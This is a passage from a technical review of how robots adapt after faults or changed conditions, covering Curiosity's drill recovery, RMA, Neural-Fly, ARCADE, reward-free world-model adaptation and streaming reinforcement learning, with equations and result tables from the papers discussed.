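| Validate | The twin drilled rocks on Earth, then Curiosity made a test hole and took a full sample | Mid-2017 to 20 May 2018 |
| Install | Engineers extended the feed for good and sent new commands before each test | Extension complete on 9 August 2017 |

The steps overlapped. The February hole was a validation test that also supplied data for the next version of the procedure. Part of the installation came before anyone had validated the technique on Mars, because the drill feed might not have lasted. Turning data into a procedure faster would have shortened only part of the 536 days, since careful experiments took much of the time.

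The rover stayed in service without its drill and kept working through most of this period. The ban on driving and arm movements lasted little more than a week, and cameras and weather instruments operated even then. Curiosity had driven 15.0 kilometres when the drill failed. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues (2020) report a total of 21.3 kilometres by August 2019, though that includes more than a year after the recovery.

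The rover drove past a layer of rock about 60 metres thick that it could not sample at the time. According to JPL's *NASA's Curiosity Rover Aims to Get Its Rhythm Back* (2018), it turned round in April 2018 and drove back so that the team could try to drill there. This was possible because the rock was still there, but a robot that misses a passing event cannot go back and observe it.

Balloch's objection about withdrawal is therefore weaker here than the distance to Mars suggests. Engineers could change the drill's behaviour by radio, and the flight software already allowed them to alter current limits and operate both brake electromagnets at once. The objection about data holds, but much of the data came from the twin, which could get a drill bit stuck without ending a mission. Few operators have a near-identical machine to spare and a team that can work on one fault for 18 months.

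### Adapting a space robot without a reward signal

A robot that learned from its own experience might recover without a twin. But ordinary reinforcement learning still needs a reward after the change, and in space there may be no way to calculate one. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026) gives the example of a robot that digs up lunar soil. A simulator can count the soil particles the robot has moved, but on the Moon the robot would struggle to measure the volume it had dug or the dust it had thrown up.

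The proposal, published in August 2026, is to learn the reward in simulation and keep using what the robot has learned. It builds on DreamerV3, whose world model includes an encoder that compresses sensor readings into a short internal description, the latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the previous ones and the robot's action, and a reward predictor estimates each latent state's reward.

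Adaptation then works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the world model and policy train together in simulation for 20 million steps. Domain randomization varies gravity, friction, mass and outside disturbances, so that the reward predictor meets many different situations.
2. After a fault, the software freezes the encoder and the reward predictor. Only the dynamics can still change.
3. The robot keeps acting, with a little random noise added to its actions so that it experiences more of the new conditions.
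4. At each step, the software compares the latent state that the dynamics predicted with the one that the encoder derives from the new sensor readings. It adjusts the dynamics to reduce the difference.
5. The policy trains in imagination, meaning on sequences of events that the corrected world model generates. The frozen reward predictor scores them.

The quantity that the fourth step reduces is

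L = KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ).

Here xₜ is the sensor reading at time t, zₜ is the latent state, and hₜ is a memory of earlier states and actions. The distribution q describes the latent state once the sensor reading is known, and p is the prediction made without it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero when they are the same. The formula has no reward term, so the robot can correct its dynamics from sensor readings alone.

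### The simulated tests

Orsula and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. They gave each robot 60 minutes of operating time to adapt and repeated each test three times.

| Task | Fault | Steps in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A rover crosses an obstacle course at a set velocity | The front-right wheel locks and can neither turn nor steer | 90,000 |
| A spacecraft follows a moving target | Three of 12 thrusters fail | 36,000 |
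| A robotic arm drives a bolt into a nut | The screwdriver's mounting bends by 15° | 180,000 |

The researchers compared four agents. The first kept its old policy and failed badly on every task. The second trained from scratch on the damaged robot and showed that the tasks were still possible, but it needed a great deal of experience. The third adapted from its earlier training and received the true reward, which a real robot would not have. It recovered quickly and performed almost as well as the agent trained from scratch.

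The reward-free agent also improved quickly at first, but it never matched the agent that received true rewards. Its performance then became erratic and declined, most of all for the spacecraft and the screwdriver. An operator using this method would need to know when to stop the agent's adaptation, and the decline might be hard to notice without a reward signal.

None of these tests ran on hardware. Computing power is another obstacle, because the method makes 2,048 policy updates for every step the robot takes. Keeping pace with the rover, which takes 25 steps a second, would require 51,200 updates a second, or about 184 million over the hour. Orsula and colleagues acknowledge that this far exceeds the power limits of computers built for space. A robot with a good radio link could send its records to Earth for training, but that would again be offline retraining with post-novelty data.

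The method would also have been a poor fit for Curiosity's drill. An hour of continuous trial movements might have broken the failing feed completely. The solution also required someone to realize that the bit should stay permanently extended and that an emergency sensor could guide the arm. Small random variations in the old drilling routine would have been unlikely to lead to that solution.

### When the old reward predictor misleads

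Orsula and colleagues attribute the later decline to drift in the latent states. The reward predictor is frozen, but one of its inputs, the memory hₜ, comes from the part of the model that continues to change. After enough updates, the same numbers may represent a different physical situation, but the predictor still scores them as it did before. The agent with true rewards did not decline in the same way, which supports this explanation, although the paper has no experiment that isolates the drift.

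A fault can also change what the sensor readings mean. If a screwdriver is bent, the joint angles that used to put its tip on the bolt now put it beside the bolt. If none of the robot's sensors detects the bend, the frozen encoder will represent the arm as correctly aligned, and the reward predictor may score a miss as a success.

The old reward may also leave out something that has become important. A reward predictor trained before Curiosity's drill failed would probably not have learned to penalise movements of the drill feed. After the failure, any such movement could have been the feed's last. Varied simulations help only if they include the relevant kind of damage.

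Training in imagination makes these errors more serious, because it optimises the policy for predicted reward and can therefore steer it towards situations that the predictor overrates. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which presents another method for adapting robots, also uses frozen networks to judge success in imagined sequences. However, it trains no reward model for one of its world models, because that world model is too inaccurate to optimise a policy in.

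An accurate reward predictor may not be enough either. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), a policy had forgotten one of four tasks, and the experimenters tried to restore the skill from a frozen world model. DreamerV3's standard training in imagination failed in all three runs. Training the policy to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined attempts, as graded by the frozen reward and value predictors, worked in all three. The predictors evidently still held useful information about the task that the standard method did not use. But the environment in that experiment had not changed, so it is unclear whether imitation would also prevent the decline that Orsula and colleagues found in damaged robots.

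## Drones and legged robots that adjust without retraining

A walking robot whose foot slips has a fraction of a second to change its step before it falls. Engineers could keep Curiosity's drill still while they worked out what was wrong with it, but a drone in a gust has to correct its flight at once. Even a short round of data collection can take too long. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) argue in *RMA* that a robot with no experience of rocky ground would fall often while gathering three to five minutes of walking data, and that the falls could seriously damage it.

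Two kinds of methods avoid this delay by doing the slow learning before deployment. In the first, a small network estimates hidden conditions, such as load or friction, from the robot's latest movements and passes the estimate to the policy. In the second, a control program uses features learned in advance and adjusts only a few coefficients during operation. Both leave the main network unchanged while the robot works.

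### Estimating load and friction from recent movement

The same motor command moves a leg differently when the robot carries a heavy load or stands on oil. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, uses these differences to estimate what has changed. They tested it on the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. All its training takes place in simulation, in two phases:

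1. The robot learns to walk while the simulator reveals the hidden conditions. These are a list eₜ of 17 numbers: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder μ compresses the list to eight numbers, zₜ = μ(eₜ). The policy π then chooses the next joint positions, aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ), where xₜ is the robot's state. PPO trains the encoder and the policy together.
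2. A second network, the adaptation module g, learns to do without the simulator's list. It estimates zₜ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second: ẑₜ = g(xₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₅₀, …, aₜ₋₁). The simulator knows the correct zₜ, so training can simply reduce the squared error ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖².

In the second phase, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first. If it used the correct values, it would always walk smoothly, and the module would never learn what a stumble indicates.

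The first phase took about a day on a desktop computer and simulated 1.2 billion time steps, which is 139 days of continuous walking at the robot's rate of 100 commands a second. The second phase took three hours. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second without changing any network parameters.

Kumar and colleagues wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and poured oil on a plastic sheet, and the robot crossed it in 90% of runs. It also carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although it had trained with loads of at most 6 kilograms. The manufacturer's controller began to struggle at 8 kilograms. Without the adaptation module, the robot mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but did not move forward. These indoor tests had only five trials per condition, so the larger comparison comes from simulation, with three trained policies and 1,000 episodes for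 each.

| Method | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Robust policy trained on the same variations, with no estimate | 62.4% |
| Policy that receives estimates of the physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Policy whose zₜ comes from an offline search using 40,000 trial steps | 41.7% |

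Estimating the physical quantities directly worked less well than estimating RMA's eight numbers. One likely reason is that different causes can have the same effect. For example, a heavy load and weak motors both make the robot sag, and the policy doesn't need to distinguish between them to respond correctly.

The offline search came last because any result it reached was out of date before the robot could use it. The conditions changed on average once every 100 steps, or once a second. The search's 40,000 trial steps amount to almost seven minutes of walking, in which the conditions would change about 400 times.

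### Adjusting a few coefficients in flight

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, apply the second kind of method to a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They considered it impossible to update a whole network on board as fast as a drone's control loop runs. Neural-Fly therefore splits the unexplained force of the air into a fixed part and an adjustable part:

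f(q, q̇, w) ≈ φ(q, q̇) a(w).

Here q and q̇ describe the drone's position and motion, and w is the wind. The neural network φ produces features that are the same in every wind. The 12 coefficients in a weight these features, and only the coefficients change in flight.

To train φ, the researchers flew the drone for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from zero to 6.1 metres per second. A second network learned to identify the wind from φ's features, while φ learned features that made this difficult. This was meant to keep information about the wind out of φ, so that the coefficients would have to represent it. Training on these 12 minutes of data took five minutes on a desktop computer.

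In flight, the program changes its estimate â of the coefficients according to

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs.

The first term pulls the coefficients towards zero, which helps keep them stable when the flight data contain little information about some of them. The second adjusts the coefficients to reduce the difference between the predicted aerodynamic force φâ and the measured force y. The third adjusts them based on s, which combines the drone's errors in position and velocity. The matrix P controls how fast each coefficient changes, R reflects the expected measurement error, and λ sets the strength of the pull towards zero.

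An invented example with one coefficient shows how quickly such updates can work. Suppose the true coefficient a jumps from 1 to 2 and each update removes half the remaining error:

âₖ₊₁ = âₖ + ½(a − âₖ).

The estimate moves from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so the error falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Neural-Fly's control loop runs 50 times a second, and at that rate three updates take 0.06 seconds.

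Such large corrections also pass measurement noise into the estimate. If each update used a noisy reading of a with variance σ², the estimate's variance would settle at σ²/3. The average of 100 readings has a variance of σ²/100, but it responds slowly to change. If 100 old readings gave 1 and three new ones gave 2, the average of all 103 would still be 0.97 too low.

O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. They compared Neural-Fly with a conventional controller that corrects model errors slowly and with two adaptive controllers, INDI and L1, which estimate the force of the air directly, without learned features. The table gives the quadrotor's average distance from the intended path in centimetres.

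| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

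Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind tested, including winds stronger than any in its training data. Its error was 37% smaller than INDI's in wind of 4.2 metres per second, but only 14% smaller at 12.1. Outdoors, in a breeze of up to about 4.9 metres per second, its average error was 7.5 centimetres. The drone had to rely on GPS there, which made its estimates of the force of the air less precise.

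### Detecting a sudden change

A dropped load changes a drone's behaviour from one moment to the next, and data from before the drop then mislead the model. Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE*, keep the division between fixed features and adjustable coefficients but add a way to recognise such moments. Their model of the drone's motion is

xₖ₊₁ = f₀(xₖ, uₖ) + θₖφₖ + noise.

The function f₀ is a simple physical model that predicts the next state from the current state xₖ and the control command uₖ. The vector φₖ contains eight learned features, and the matrix θₖ contains the coefficients. For each row of coefficients, the program stores a mean m and a covariance Σ, which describes how uncertain the mean is. In steady conditions, Σ shrinks as data accumulate, so each new observation moves the mean less.

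The program processes each new observation as follows:

1. It calculates δₖ, the difference between the drone's actual movement and the prediction of f₀.
2. It calculates the likelihood of δₖ if the old coefficients still hold, L₀, and if a change has occurred, L₁. In the second case it treats the old coefficients as less certain, which makes a surprising result more likely.
3. It combines the two using Bayes' rule. The probability of a change is ρL₁ / (ρL₁ + (1 − ρ)L₀), where ρ is the probability of a change at any given step before the program considers the new observation.
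4. It updates the coefficients for both cases: Σₖ⁻¹ = γΣₖ₋₁⁻¹ + φₖφₖᵀ/σ² and mₖ = Σₖ(γΣₖ₋₁⁻¹mₖ₋₁ + φₖδₖ/σ²). Here σ² is the variance of the noise. If nothing has changed, γ is 1. After a changepoint, γ is β², a number below 1, which reduces the weight of the old data.
5. It keeps the most probable histories of changes, 15 of them on the quadrotor, and averages their predictions. It therefore doesn't have to decide immediately whether a surprise was noise or a lasting change.

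Yadav and colleagues set ρ to 0.05. If an observation is ten times as likely after a change as without one, the probability of a change is 34%. If it is 100 times as likely, the probability is 84%.

The discount can be very mild. In a simulated test with a cart that balances a pole, β was 0.9, so one changepoint cut the weight of old data by 19%. On the quadrotor, β was 0.997, so one changepoint cut that weight by only 0.6%. The program would have to detect a change at about 115 steps in a row to halve the weight of the old data. With this setting, the response to a dropped load is closer to gradual forgetting than to the reset Yadav and colleagues describe.

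In the cart simulation, the researchers pushed the cart and made both the cart and the pole 10% lighter. ARCADE's cumulative prediction error was 5.83, compared with 10.28 without changepoint detection and 24.03 without any online update.

The real quadrotor weighed about 0.55 kilograms and trained on nine minutes of flight with rigidly attached loads of 10, 100 and 200 grams. In tests, it carried a load that swung from a cable, then released the load in mid-flight. The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the path, in centimetres, for the easiest and hardest of nine combinations of load and speed, each flown ten times.

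| Controller | 75 g at 0.5 m/s | 175 g at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed physical model | 8.6 | 26.9 |
| L1 | 8.1 | 21.8 |
| Proto-MPC, which blends models learned in advance | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| Network with only its last layer updated | 7.7 | 17.8 |
| ARCADE without changepoint detection | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| ARCADE | 5.4 | 12.0 |

In the hardest flights, ARCADE achieved most of its improvement over the fixed model even without changepoint detection. Detection mainly matters just after the release, so averaging over the whole flight dilutes its effect. Better prediction may not fully explain ARCADE's lead. On recorded flights, its prediction error was only 1% lower than Proto-MPC's, but ARCADE also changes how heavily the controller weighs deviations when its predictions are uncertain. The exact errors may not be reliable, because a separate test gives 12.0 centimetres for 175 grams at 1.5 metres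 per second, while the main results give 8.6 for the same weight and speed.

Online updates can themselves cause accidents. The network that updated only its last layer needed a very small learning rate, because larger ones made the drone unstable and led to crashes.

ARCADE's calculations ran on a desktop graphics processor that exchanged data with the drone over Wi-Fi, so a drone that lost this link could not adapt in the same way. Neural-Fly ran on board the drone, on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a credit card. This makes it better suited to a machine without a data link.

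### What the designers must anticipate

None of these robots had to leave service to adjust, so Balloch's objection about withdrawal does not apply as long as the adjustment is good enough. His objection about data is harder to dismiss. The robots do use post-novelty data, but RMA needs only half a second of it because its module was trained beforehand to interpret such data. Likewise, the policy that learns to try different keys improves on the 1/k limit only after training with locks that change.

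Designers provide this training through domain randomization, choosing which quantities to vary in the simulations and by how much. *RMA* states that the training situations should include those the robot will encounter. *Beyond Robustness* (2025) trains four-legged robots to carry unknown moving loads. It varies the mass and balance of the body and legs, friction, motor strength, controller settings and the delay before an action takes effect, but it does not include broken joints.

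A new load is hardly a novelty in Balloch's sense for a robot that has trained with many loads. These methods work best when designers have foreseen which conditions might change but not the exact values they will take.

These robots can sometimes handle conditions that their training didn't include. RMA's training included no stairs, but the robot got down a flight on a hiking trail in 70% of trials. A step down probably disturbs the legs much as the simulator's uneven ground did. Designers can rarely tell in advance which unfamiliar conditions will resemble the training in this way.

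Engineers can also add an estimator to an existing policy, but they still have to provide varied conditions to train it on. *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen, 2024) starts with a policy trained on stored data and adds two networks. One estimates the current conditions from the last ten steps, and the other uses that estimate to propose a correction. The final action is 75% the old policy's and 25% the correction.

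The simulated robots learned to make these corrections in episodes where the researchers changed body-part masses and joint damping by up to 25%. Starting from the medium-quality datasets, the method scored 92.9 on a running robot, compared with 83.4 for Adaptive BC, which fine-tunes the policy without estimating the conditions. On a hopping robot, Adaptive BC scored higher, 102.6 to 94.7, so estimating the conditions separately is not always worth the added complexity.

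### Changes outside the training range

Neural-Fly's theory shows why faster updates cannot correct every error. O'Connell and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the drone's position error q̃ eventually satisfies

‖q̃‖ ≤ sup [C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖)],

where sup means the largest value over time and the Cs are constants. The term ε is measurement noise, and ȧ is the speed at which the correct coefficients change. The term d is the part of the air force that the features cannot reproduce with any coefficients.

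Suppose the only feature is speed v, so the predicted force is av, but the true force after a change is v². At speed 1 the correct coefficient is 1, and at speed 3 it is 3. No single coefficient works for the whole flight, so the program has to keep changing it as the drone's speed changes. To fix this, engineers would have to add a new feature, which means training φ again.

RMA has a similar limit because its module always produces eight numbers, even for a condition unlike any in its training, and nothing in them indicates that the estimate is unreliable. ARCADE calculates its uncertainty, but Yadav and colleagues leave to future work a systematic test of those calculations in conditions that the model does not fit.

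A good estimate also cannot give a robot more power. Neural-Fly's drone can produce thrust of up to 2.2 times its weight, and O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near such limits needs further research.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that simply widening the training range can have drawbacks. They tested TRON 1, a two-legged robot of about 19 kilograms, with a 15-kilogram load and on slippery ground. The narrow training range included loads of up to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2. The wide range went up to 20 kilograms and down to a friction coefficient of 0.05, so it covered both test conditions. The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

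| Method | 15 kg load | Slippery ground (friction 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3% | 54% |
| Wide range | 0% | 0% |
| RMA with the wide range | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator adjusted to match the robot's data | 96% | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 97% | 99% |

The policy with the wide range learned to crouch so deeply that it walked on its knees. This kept it stable, but the researchers required upright walking and counted it as a failure. RMA did far better with the same range, which suggests that estimating the conditions makes widening the range less harmful. But RMA's success with the heavy load varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

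A wrong friction estimate can be worse than none. The program that adjusted the simulator to match the robot's data estimated the friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time. The policy with the narrow range had no friction estimate but succeeded about half the time.

The comparison with RMA is also uneven, because Dai and colleagues' method trained on data from the test conditions and RMA did not. *CARO* (2026) compares adaptation methods more strictly. All of them train on flat ground with the same variations, including an added mass of at most 3 kilograms, so differences in performance on new terrain or under heavier loads reflect the methods rather than the training range.

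On the real TRON 1, the policy with the narrow range failed all five trials with the load and all five on oiled plastic. To adapt the policy, Dai and colleagues ran 20 different policies on the robot for about 30 minutes in each condition, used the records to correct a learned model of the robot's motion, and retrained the policy inside that model. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four trials with the load and all five on the oil.

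This is offline retraining with data collected after the novelty appears, so Balloch's objection about data applies again. Kumar and colleagues worried that even three to five minutes of data collection could cause falls. Dai and colleagues limited the danger by using policies close to the original, mainly versions saved late in its training and copies with moderate random noise, but they leave safer data collection to future work.

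They could not record only the best available policy. When trained on one policy's data, their model predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in the simulator. In a separate simulated test with 40,000 transitions, data from a single policy led to a normalised return of 0.15, compared with 0.90 for data from 320 policies. A robot that meets a condition outside its training range may therefore have to try several ways of walking before it learns one that works.

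## Robots that keep training while they operate

When conditions fall outside a robot's training range, a new estimate of its load may not be enough, and its network may have to change. Dai and colleagues changed their robot's network offline, after half an hour of recorded walking. A robot can also train its network while it works.

In streaming reinforcement learning, the robot updates its network after every action and then discards the experience. In triggered fine-tuning, it keeps its network fixed until its predictions start to fail, then stores new experience and trains on it until its behaviour settles. Both methods answer Balloch's two objections, because the robot stays in service and collects its own data after the novelty appears. However, the robot works for minutes or hours under policies that nobody has tested.

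### Learning from each experience once

Most deep reinforcement learning programs store experience in a buffer and train on batches of it. PPO, a common method, usually keeps a few thousand recent steps. SAC, another common method, may keep a million, and just after the environment changes suddenly, nearly all of those steps come from before the change.

Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, present a family of methods that need no buffer. One of them, Stream-AC, trains two networks: the policy, and a value network v that predicts the return from each state. After every action, the value network learns as follows:

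1. The robot has acted in state s, received the reward r and arrived in state s′.
2. The program calculates the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s). This compares the earlier prediction with a new one that includes the reward just received.
3. It updates the eligibility trace, z ← γλz + g. The gradient g shows how a small change in each parameter would change v(s), and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how fast older gradients fade.
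4. It changes the parameters, w ← w + αδz, where α is the step size, and discards the experience.

Suppose v predicted a return of 10, the reward was 1, the prediction for the next state is 8, and γ is 0.99. Then δ = 1 + 7.92 − 10 = −1.08, so the result was worse than predicted. The policy has its own trace, built from the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions it chose. The update makes recent actions less probable when δ is negative and more probable when δ is positive. With λ = 0.8, an action taken ten steps ago has about 10% of the weight of the latest one. A robot that falls can therefore become less likely to repeat the step that unbalanced it, even though it kept no record of that step.

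This rule usually fails with deep networks unless something restrains it. Elsayed and colleagues cut the buffers of three standard methods to a single experience and also tested two older streaming methods. On 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, the methods' median scores stayed close to those of an agent acting at random, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. Averaging over a batch limits the influence of any one unusual experience, whereas in streaming that experience alone determines the update.

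Stream-AC rescales the sensor readings and rewards, normalises the values inside each network layer, and limits the size of each update. Its first optimizer, ObGD, uses as its step size the smaller of α and 1/(κ·max(|δ|, 1)·‖z‖₁). Here κ is a constant and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace. If α′ is the step size after this limit, the parameters together change by at most

α′|δ|‖z‖₁ ≤ |δ| / (κ·max(|δ|, 1)) ≤ 1/κ,

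however surprising the experience was. The current version of Stream-AC instead limits the change in each parameter to less than α.

*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the step size that would produce a desired change in the network's output. For a linear prediction w·x with error δ and step size α, adding αδx to the weights changes the prediction by αδ‖x‖², so removing half the error requires α = 1/(2‖x‖²). The method approximates this for deep networks and often performs comparably to methods that use buffers.

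Elsayed and colleagues tested recovery from sudden changes by training a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction coefficient switched between 2.0 and 0.02 every 2 million steps. Stream-AC recovered after every switch, and each time a friction level returned, it did at least as well as it had the previous time at that level. SAC collapsed at the first switch and never recovered. PPO did not collapse, but it also did not improve each time a friction level returned, as Stream-AC did. Old data in SAC's buffer cannot fully explain its failure, because the buffer held only data collected since the switch well before the next one. Elsayed and colleagues do not establish how much of Stream-AC's advantage comes from having no buffer and how much from its other features.

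### A quadruped with a broken leg

The robots in those tests learned from scratch, but a deployed robot starts with a working policy. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (September 2026), Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues tested whether streaming can adapt such a policy. They used a simulated ANYmal C, a four-legged robot that had learned with ordinary PPO to walk to a goal.

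The robot first continued to learn for 500,000 steps in the familiar environment, a period the researchers call the warm-start. One of three changes followed, and the robot had 1.5 million steps to adapt:

- **Broken leg.** The three motors of the back left leg stopped responding to commands.
- **Goal shift.** The goals appeared in a different area.
- **Slippery floor.** The friction of the ground changed. The paper prints the new coefficient as −1.8, which is impossible and probably a misprint, so it is unclear how slippery the floor was.

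The researchers compared five versions of Stream-AC. One used Adam, the standard optimizer for neural networks. The others used ObGD or AdaptiveObGD, which also scales each parameter's update according to the usual size of its updates. One of the AdaptiveObGD versions added layer normalisation, and another added continual backpropagation, which resets parts of the network that have stopped contributing.

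Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused learning and measured the success rate over 50 attempts. The table gives the highest rate after the change, followed by the average over the whole adaptation period. All figures are means of five runs.

| Method | Broken leg | Goal shift | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no further learning | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with batches | 41% / 11% | 6% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
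| PPO with batches, no warm-start | 49% / 16% | 9% / 1% | 4% / 0% |
| Streaming with Adam | 19% / 8% | 11% / 3% | 3% / 0% |
| Streaming with ObGD | 94% / 64% | 81% / 31% | 42% / 11% |
| Streaming with AdaptiveObGD | 97% / 75% | 66% / 18% | 37% / 10% |
| AdaptiveObGD with continual backpropagation | 92% / 70% | 60% / 25% | 34% / 15% |
| AdaptiveObGD with layer normalisation | 86% / 54% | 85% / 44% | 68% / 28% |

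The improvement of up to 90% reported in the paper's abstract refers to the broken leg, where the success rate rose from 6.0% to a peak of 96.8%. This was a gain of about 91 percentage points over a policy that did not learn, and about 48 points over the better of the two PPO baselines.

Peak success rates also overstate how well a method works, because each is the best of about 150 measurements. A policy with a constant success rate of 70% would typically reach about 86% in its best set of 50 attempts. Averages better reflect what an operator would experience. On average, streaming worked well on the broken leg, but even the best version succeeded only 28% of the time on the slippery floor.

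The choice of optimizer made more difference than streaming. With Adam, streaming did worse than PPO on the broken leg and little better on the other changes. All four versions with bounded updates beat PPO on every change. But PPO used Adam throughout, so the study does not separate the benefit of streaming from the benefit of bounded updates.

Robots that handled objects recovered less well. A simulated arm that had to push a cube to a new position peaked at 78% with layer normalisation, then fell to about 20%. A humanoid with impaired joints, which had to carry a box between tables, improved from 8% to a peak of 25%. With the quadruped's settings, the policies for these tasks broke down even before the change, so the researchers had to retune the settings extensively. An operator could do that tuning before deployment, but could not check whether the new settings would allow recovery from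 an unknown change.

All these results come from simulation. At 20 actions a second, 1.5 million steps would take a real robot almost 21 hours.

### Fine-tuning when predictions fail

A robot that trains all the time risks making a working policy worse. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, March 2026) presents a method that retrains the robot only when there is evidence of a change. The method uses DreamerV3, whose world model predicts both sensor readings and rewards.

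The robot first trains until its performance levels off, and then works with fixed parameters. At each step, the world model predicts the next 15 steps, and the program later compares these predictions with what happened. For one sensor reading x, the error is

eₜ = (1/15) Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, summed over i = 1 to 15,

where x̂ is the predicted value. The program averages this error over all the readings and calculates a second error for the reward. Fine-tuning starts when either one lies more than three standard deviations from its recent average.

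The two errors help detect different failures. A change can alter the robot's movements without affecting the task, or reduce its reward without making most readings harder to predict. At 20 steps a second, the program has to wait 0.75 seconds before it can score a complete prediction. That delay is short enough for starting retraining but too long for preventing a fall.

The threshold could trigger false alarms and miss real changes. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, they would exceed it by chance about once in 370 checks, or every 18 seconds at 20 checks a second. Real errors don't fit either assumption exactly, and Domberg and Schildbach report no false-alarm rate. A slow change could go unnoticed because the average would rise along with the error.

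Once fine-tuning starts, the robot keeps working and stores its new experience. DreamerV3's ordinary training loop uses that experience to correct the world model and retrains the policy on trajectories simulated by the world model. The program excludes all data from before the change, since they may describe conditions that no longer hold.

The stopping rule also has to work without a human judge. The program monitors the two prediction errors, the reward and three internal measures:

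- The dynamics loss shows how well the world model predicts what happens next.
- The advantage magnitude shows how much better the policy's chosen actions are than the value network expected. A high value means that the policy is still finding improvements.
- The value loss shows how accurately the program predicts long-term returns.

Training is complete when these measures have settled. A single good value is not enough, because the policy can appear finished when the world model does not yet contain the harder situations, and the world model can appear finished until the policy produces new behavior. If the measures never settle, the program ends training unfinished.

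### The simulated ANYmal and the real model car

Domberg and Schildbach also tested a simulated ANYmal with a milder fault than a dead leg, cutting the speed of the three motors in its right hind leg to a third. The robot tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell. On average over nine runs, its gait became stable again after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, though the slowest run continued fine-tuning for about 17,000 steps. In another run, the measures never settled and the program stopped the attempt.

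The real-world test used a one-tenth-scale model car. It had trained for 10 million steps in simulation, with a reward for forward speed and a penalty for hitting the edge of the track. On the real track it drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. The program detected the mismatch and began fine-tuning. Driving became stable after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and the reward reached its simulated level after about 40,000, or 33 minutes.

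The move from simulation to reality was hardly a novelty in Balloch's sense, because the researchers had planned it. They then pulled socks over the rear wheels to reduce grip. The car began to spin in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. Within another 10,000 steps, it had learned to drive more slowly.

The socks made predictions of how fast the car turned much worse, but they barely changed the average error across all the sensor readings. Without the reward, the program might have missed the change.

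Domberg and Schildbach see no fundamental reason why their method could not adapt to any change, given enough time and a suitable learning algorithm. The failed ANYmal run is a reason for caution, and a damaged machine may not last long enough to adapt. Curiosity's drill feed, for example, got worse with use.

### Rewards, computing power and safe mistakes

Both methods need a reward after the change. The car could measure its speed and detect collisions. In another experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, a real four-legged robot learned to turn towards a set direction, with a reward from its magnetometer. For many useful tasks, no sensor measures the reward, so Orsula and colleagues tried to replace it with a predictor learned in simulation. A faulty reward sensor would be worse than a missing reward, because the robot would learn from false scores.

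Streaming needs little computing power. Elsayed and colleagues ran it on a 4.5 by 2.5 centimetre microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. The program learned the video game Pong from small images, and its win rate rose from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps. Storing a million such images would take about a gigabyte, and the 12 million parameters of Domberg and Schildbach's DreamerV3 model, at four bytes each, would need more than 90 times the microcontroller's memory.

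Streaming agents save memory, but *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes them as notoriously inefficient in their use of data. Its method also trains the network to predict its own future internal representations, so that it learns more from each image. The program outperformed earlier streaming methods on video games and still ran on a few processor cores. A robot, however, may run out of attempts it can make safely before it runs out of memory.

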